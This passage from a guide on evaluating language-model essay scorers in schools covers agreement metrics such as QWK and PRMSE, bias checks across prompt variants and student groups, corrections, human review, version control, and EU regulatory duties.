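Limiting how far the model's agreement with human raters can fall below the raters' agreement with each other partly deals with this, but the limit is easy to meet when the raters barely agree. *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (2025) reports a model whose QWK was only between 0.2 and 0.4 on narrow writing criteria, which was similar to the agreement between human raters on several of them. This is a reason to fix the rubric or train the raters, since neither the model's scores nor the raters' are dependable enough for a decision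 about a student.

Verbal labels for QWK are also confusing because their thresholds differ between papers. Tian and colleagues call agreement "substantial" above 0.70, while *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) uses a scale on which "substantial" starts at 0.60. *Beyond Holistic Scores* also points out that the quadratic penalty may not fit the rubric. For example, QWK gives a one-point error at the pass mark the same weight as one between the top two scores, although only the first changes who passes.

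ETS researchers have proposed a different measure, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting the true score) / (variance of the true scores)

The true score is the average that a response would get from a very large number of raters. Nobody can observe it, but evaluators can estimate the size of the raters' errors from responses that two people scored. A PRMSE of 1 means the scorer predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every response the average score.

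Unlike QWK, PRMSE doesn't fall just because the human scores are noisy. Casabianca and colleagues mention one item with a QWK of 0.86 and a standardised mean difference of 0.01, both well within the limits, but a PRMSE of 0.25. PRMSE had no accepted cut-off when they wrote, so it works better as an extra check than as another pass mark.

### Applying the limits to the narrative-writing scorer

The best prompt from the evidence-centred design experiment, which combined a structured instruction with five explained examples, makes a good test case.

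| | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWK, model and human | 0.814 | 0.845 | 0.886 |
| QWK, human and human | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Drop | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.064 |
| QWK expected from a scorer as good as one rater | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

All three grades meet the 0.70 minimum for QWK, but grade 6 exceeds the limit on the drop from the human QWK to the model's. Grade 7 is within that limit by 0.005, too little to be a clear pass. With 500 essays, a rough 95% interval for the model's QWK in grade 7 runs from 0.82 to 0.87, so the drop could be between 0.07 and 0.12. The model's QWK also comes from a smaller sample than the human QWK, and a different mix of scores in that sample could change the drop.

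The last row applies Uto's formula, treating human-human QWK as the reliability of one rater and assuming that the reference score is the average of two raters' scores. The model falls short of that standard in every grade.

Xiong and colleagues do not report the standardised mean difference or any results by student group, although checking results by group is one of their design principles. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the scorer meets the remaining limits. I would not use the grade 6 scores to set students' grades, and I would want more evidence before using the other two.

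### Testing the worst plausible variant

A scorer should pass with the prompt the school chose and with every variant that someone might realistically use. In the invented results for the history essay, the original prompt had a bias of −0.05 points. With a standard deviation of 1 point, that is well within the 0.15 limit. The variant without a model answer had a bias of +0.15, at the limit, and the one that asked for strictness about unsupported claims had a bias of −0.35, far outside it.

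If the model scores poorly with one variant of the prompt, the school can improve the prompt or make that variant unlikely to be used, for example by locking the instruction so that teachers can't add the line about strictness. Locking the prompt doesn't help if the failure comes from ordinary synonyms or a new draw of examples, because the chosen wording or examples may have passed the test by luck.

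Another set of five examples is the obvious variant to try with the narrative-writing scorer, because its success depends on the examples and the experiment used only one set per grade. Without any examples, the structured prompt would exceed the limit on the drop in all three grades.

Judging models by their worst results across prompt variants can change which one is the best choice. On the vision exam, the most accurate open set-up that Habibullah and colleagues tested was GLM-4-32B without the breakdown of points, with an MAE of 2.68. But the strict preamble made GLM-4-32B far less accurate and had much less effect on Qwen3-Coder-480B, so Qwen would be the safer choice if instructors can edit the prompt. Qwen would still be a poor choice for the machine learning exam, where it gave students 9.52 points too many with the neutral prompt.

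The school should settle the list of plausible variants before it sees the results. With a small sample, the worst of many variants will look worse than it is, so if that variant fails narrowly, the school should test more responses before rejecting the scores.

### Checks by score level and student group

A model can have a good overall QWK and still almost never recognise responses at a particular score level. For seven of the ten writing criteria in the subtrait study, the model correctly identified no more than 10% of the responses at one or more score levels. In the grade 6 narratives, even with the best prompt, the model gave a 4 to only 40 of the 100 essays that deserved one.

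For each human score, the school should report the model's share of exact matches and its average difference from that score, alongside the same figures for a second human rater. Errors at the ends of the scale can only go in one direction, so some bias there is normal. But if the second rater matches 85% of the top scores and the model matches 40%, the scale's limits can't explain the gap.

Group differences can appear even in a scorer that testing experts have refined for years. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) examines notable gaps between human scores and scores from e-rater, ETS's older scoring program, for certain demographic groups on the GRE. Baumartz and colleagues cite a newer system for scoring scientific arguments, also built without language models, that gave lower ratings to English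 learners.

The basic check is to calculate the standardised mean difference separately for each group. Comparing students who received the same human score also helps, because a model that bunches its scores in the middle will overscore any group with a low average score and underscore any group with a high one, even if it gives equally good work the same score.

Small groups are the main difficulty, because estimating the scorer's bias for a group to within 0.1 points can take about 250 responses from that group. Walsh and Ivan chose a sample of more than 500 responses to estimate standardised effects with similar precision, but only 29 of their 318 students identified as Black and 12 as Southeast Asian. If a school's sample includes only 15 English learners, finding no significant difference doesn't show that the scorer is fair to them.

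A school can get some of the missing evidence by altering responses. Walsh and Ivan added random spelling errors to answers on their test of personal and professional skills, where spelling wasn't supposed to count. The average score fell from 3.11 with the original text to 2.98 when 30% of characters had an error, and to 1.70 at 50%, when the text was close to unreadable. Random errors differ from those that dyslexic students or English learners make, so a school should imitate real errors from its own students' work.

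Human scores may be unfair to a group too. Agreement with them can't reveal a bias that the model and the raters share.

### Subtracting a measured bias

If a scorer fails because it is too harsh or too generous, the easiest fix is to subtract the measured bias from its scores, as Kucia and colleagues recommend. A school can also spread out scores that are too close together, but neither correction improves the model's ability to tell good work from bad.

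Suppose human scores average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0, the model's average 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the correlation between them is 0.75. Uto's approximation gives these results:

| | QWK | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Bias removed | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Bias removed and spread matched | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Matching the spread of the model's scores to that of the human scores raises QWK above 0.70, but leaves a slightly larger typical error than removing the bias alone does. Casabianca and colleagues explain that giving the model's scores the same mean and standard deviation as the human ones maximises QWK, but isn't necessarily the best scaling by other measures. The correlation stays at 0.75 throughout.

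Rounding can cancel the correction. If a model gives whole-number scores that average 0.3 points too low, adding 0.3 turns every 3 into 3.3, which rounds back to 3. The school has to keep the decimals or average several scores before it rounds.

A correction for one exam may be wrong for the next, as the two programming exams show. Applying the same correction to everyone also leaves group differences in place. Correcting each group separately would close the average gap, but two students who wrote the same essay could then get different scores because they belong to different groups.

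### Averaging over prompts or models

Averaging a student's scores over several prompt wordings makes the result depend less on the choice of wording, but it doesn't remove errors that the wordings share, and each extra prompt requires another model call.

Different models can share errors too, as the three in the UK psychology study often did. Baumartz and colleagues cite an annotation study in which combining models wasn't enough by itself, but pairing two with opposite biases improved the results. This pairing is another form of bias correction, and the two biases may no longer cancel if one model marks a new exam more generously.

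### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can correct more than a constant bias. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on human marks from one or both programming exams. The table gives the models' average MAE on students held out from training, with the gap between the two human graders for comparison.

| Training data | Vision exam | Machine learning exam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.54 | 7.95 |
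| Vision exam only | 1.90 | 5.36 |
| Machine learning exam only | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Both exams | 1.87 | 3.41 |
| Gap between human graders | 2.83 | 5.19 |

Training on both exams also nearly removed the effect of the harsh preambles, although a lenient preamble still changed one model's MAE by up to 1.81 points. Before training, the worst model was off by more than 10 marks for 43 of the 114 vision students. Afterwards, no model was off by that much for more than one student.

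Training on one exam helped with the other, but not enough to bring the average error below the gap between the human graders. The scoring therefore needs to be tested on each new exam, which probably also needs its own graded answers. The training took thousands of graded answers, all from one university.

One practical advantage is that a school that runs its own open model can keep the same version for as long as it likes.

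### Sending uncertain cases to people

A school can let the model score the clear cases and have people score the rest. It can flag a response for human scoring when the model's score changes between prompt variants or is close to a pass mark, or when the program can't read the model's reply. Whatever rule the school picks, it needs to check on human-scored work that the model makes more errors on flagged responses than on the others.

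Suppose a model puts 100 of 1,000 history essays on the wrong side of the cutoff for the support class. The school sends the 200 essays with the least stable scores to teachers, and these include 60 of the 100 errors. If the teachers correct all 60, 40 errors remain among the other 800 essays, or 5%. This check misses scores that are stable but wrong, so teachers should also read a random sample of those 800 essays.

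Some large programmes already combine machine and human scoring. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* (2024) examines a hybrid system for the state's tests, including the scoring engine's confidence and hand-scoring procedures.

The GRE gave automated scores a smaller role. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes a check-score model, which compares the e-rater score with the score a person has already assigned. A large gap can prompt another human reading. Ramineni and Williamson report that this design and its limits on acceptable gaps kept e-rater's group differences from harming students' reported scores. The design saves less money than automated scoring with occasional review, because a person still reads every essay.

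Reviewers should score the work before they see the model's score, or they may simply agree with it.

### Deciding not to use the scores

If the model can't rank responses well enough, or nobody can check it on work from the students it will affect, the school should keep scoring by hand. Scoring by hand may also be less work for a small class. The test for the history essay takes 600 readings, because each of the 300 responses needs two human scores. A school with 250 students could score every essay twice in less time, with 500 readings.

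A model that isn't accurate enough to assign grades may still be useful for flagging essays for a second look, or for giving practice feedback that a teacher discusses with the class.

### What to freeze and record

Once a scorer passes, the school should keep everything that could change its scores:

- the exact model version, temperature, reasoning level and limit on reply length;
- the full prompt, including the rubric, the examples and their order;
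- the code that builds the prompt, extracts the score and applies any correction;
- the test results, with the date and the human scores behind them.

For each student, it should also store the model's full reply and any retrieved examples, in case of an appeal.

To detect changes in the model, the school has the system score a fixed set of responses at approval and again before each exam, then compares the new scores with the old ones. This takes no new human scoring. If the differences between the old and new scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, about 70 responses give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.1 points.

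Finding out whether this year's students write differently or whether teachers have changed their standards takes a fresh sample with new human scores, because the fixed set can't show either change.

| What changed | What to test |
|---|---|
| Model version or settings | Score the fixed set with both versions, then repeat the held-out test before switching |
| Prompt or scored examples | Repeat the held-out test, with new responses if the old ones influenced the edit |
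| Rubric | Have people score responses with the new rubric, then test again |
| Item | Collect and test human-scored responses to the new item |
| Student population | Test a fresh sample from that population, including its main groups |
| Nothing known | Score the fixed set before each exam, and a fresh human-scored sample every year |

A new item warrants a full test even if the course and the model stay the same. Across the 17 open models that marked both programming exams with the neutral prompt, the correlation between the models' error rankings on the two was −0.07, so the results of one exam were no help in choosing a model for the other.

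Switching to a better model halfway through a school year can also cause problems. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* cites simulation studies in which improvements to a scoring engine could make results less comparable over time. If the old model scores the autumn group and the new one scores the spring group, average scores may rise for reasons unrelated to learning. The school should switch models between cohorts, or rescore both groups' work with the same version.

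### Feedback and grades

The same scorer can be acceptable for practice and unacceptable for a final grade. ETS uses e-rater alongside human ratings for the GRE and TOEFL, but builds it into an online writing service for low-stakes use. A student who gets a doubtful score on a draft can ignore it or ask a teacher, but a wrong exam grade may keep them from getting a place on a course.

For practice feedback, I would accept a somewhat lower QWK if the model has no serious bias against any group of students and students know that a machine produced the score. Feedback on separate criteria needs its own check, because a correct total may come with wrong advice about what to improve. If a teacher uses practice scores to put students in ability groups, the scores are no longer low-stakes.

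A scorer used for grades should meet all the limits under the worst plausible variant, and a person should be able to change the result. Habibullah and colleagues say consequential grading decisions require human oversight, even though their best set-ups agreed with the graders better than the graders agreed with each other.

### Testing standards and the law

In the United States, the main professional reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), from three associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists. It is not a law, but it recommends that those who score complex responses by computer document the method's accuracy and the basis for using it. It also recommends gathering evidence that scores mean the same thing for relevant groups and continuing to monitor scoring quality.

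The EU AI Act classes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. This includes systems whose results steer a student's learning, so calling a score "formative" doesn't automatically take it outside the rules. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as a tool that checks a teacher's completed grading for inconsistencies. A model that checks human scores might therefore qualify, but one that gives the first or only score probably wouldn't. The exemption never covers systems that profile people.

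Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, test its accuracy and design it for human oversight. Schools that use one must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and tell the people affected. A school that turns a general chatbot into an exam scorer may take on the provider's duties, because it has given the chatbot a new high-risk purpose.

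The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Schools in the EU should check the current consolidated text before planning around either date.

EU data protection law applies in the meantime. With some exceptions, people have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and an exam result that decides admission could well have such an effect. Where an exception allows such a decision, they can usually still ask for human intervention and contest the result. Approving scores without reading the essays is unlikely to count as meaningful human involvement.
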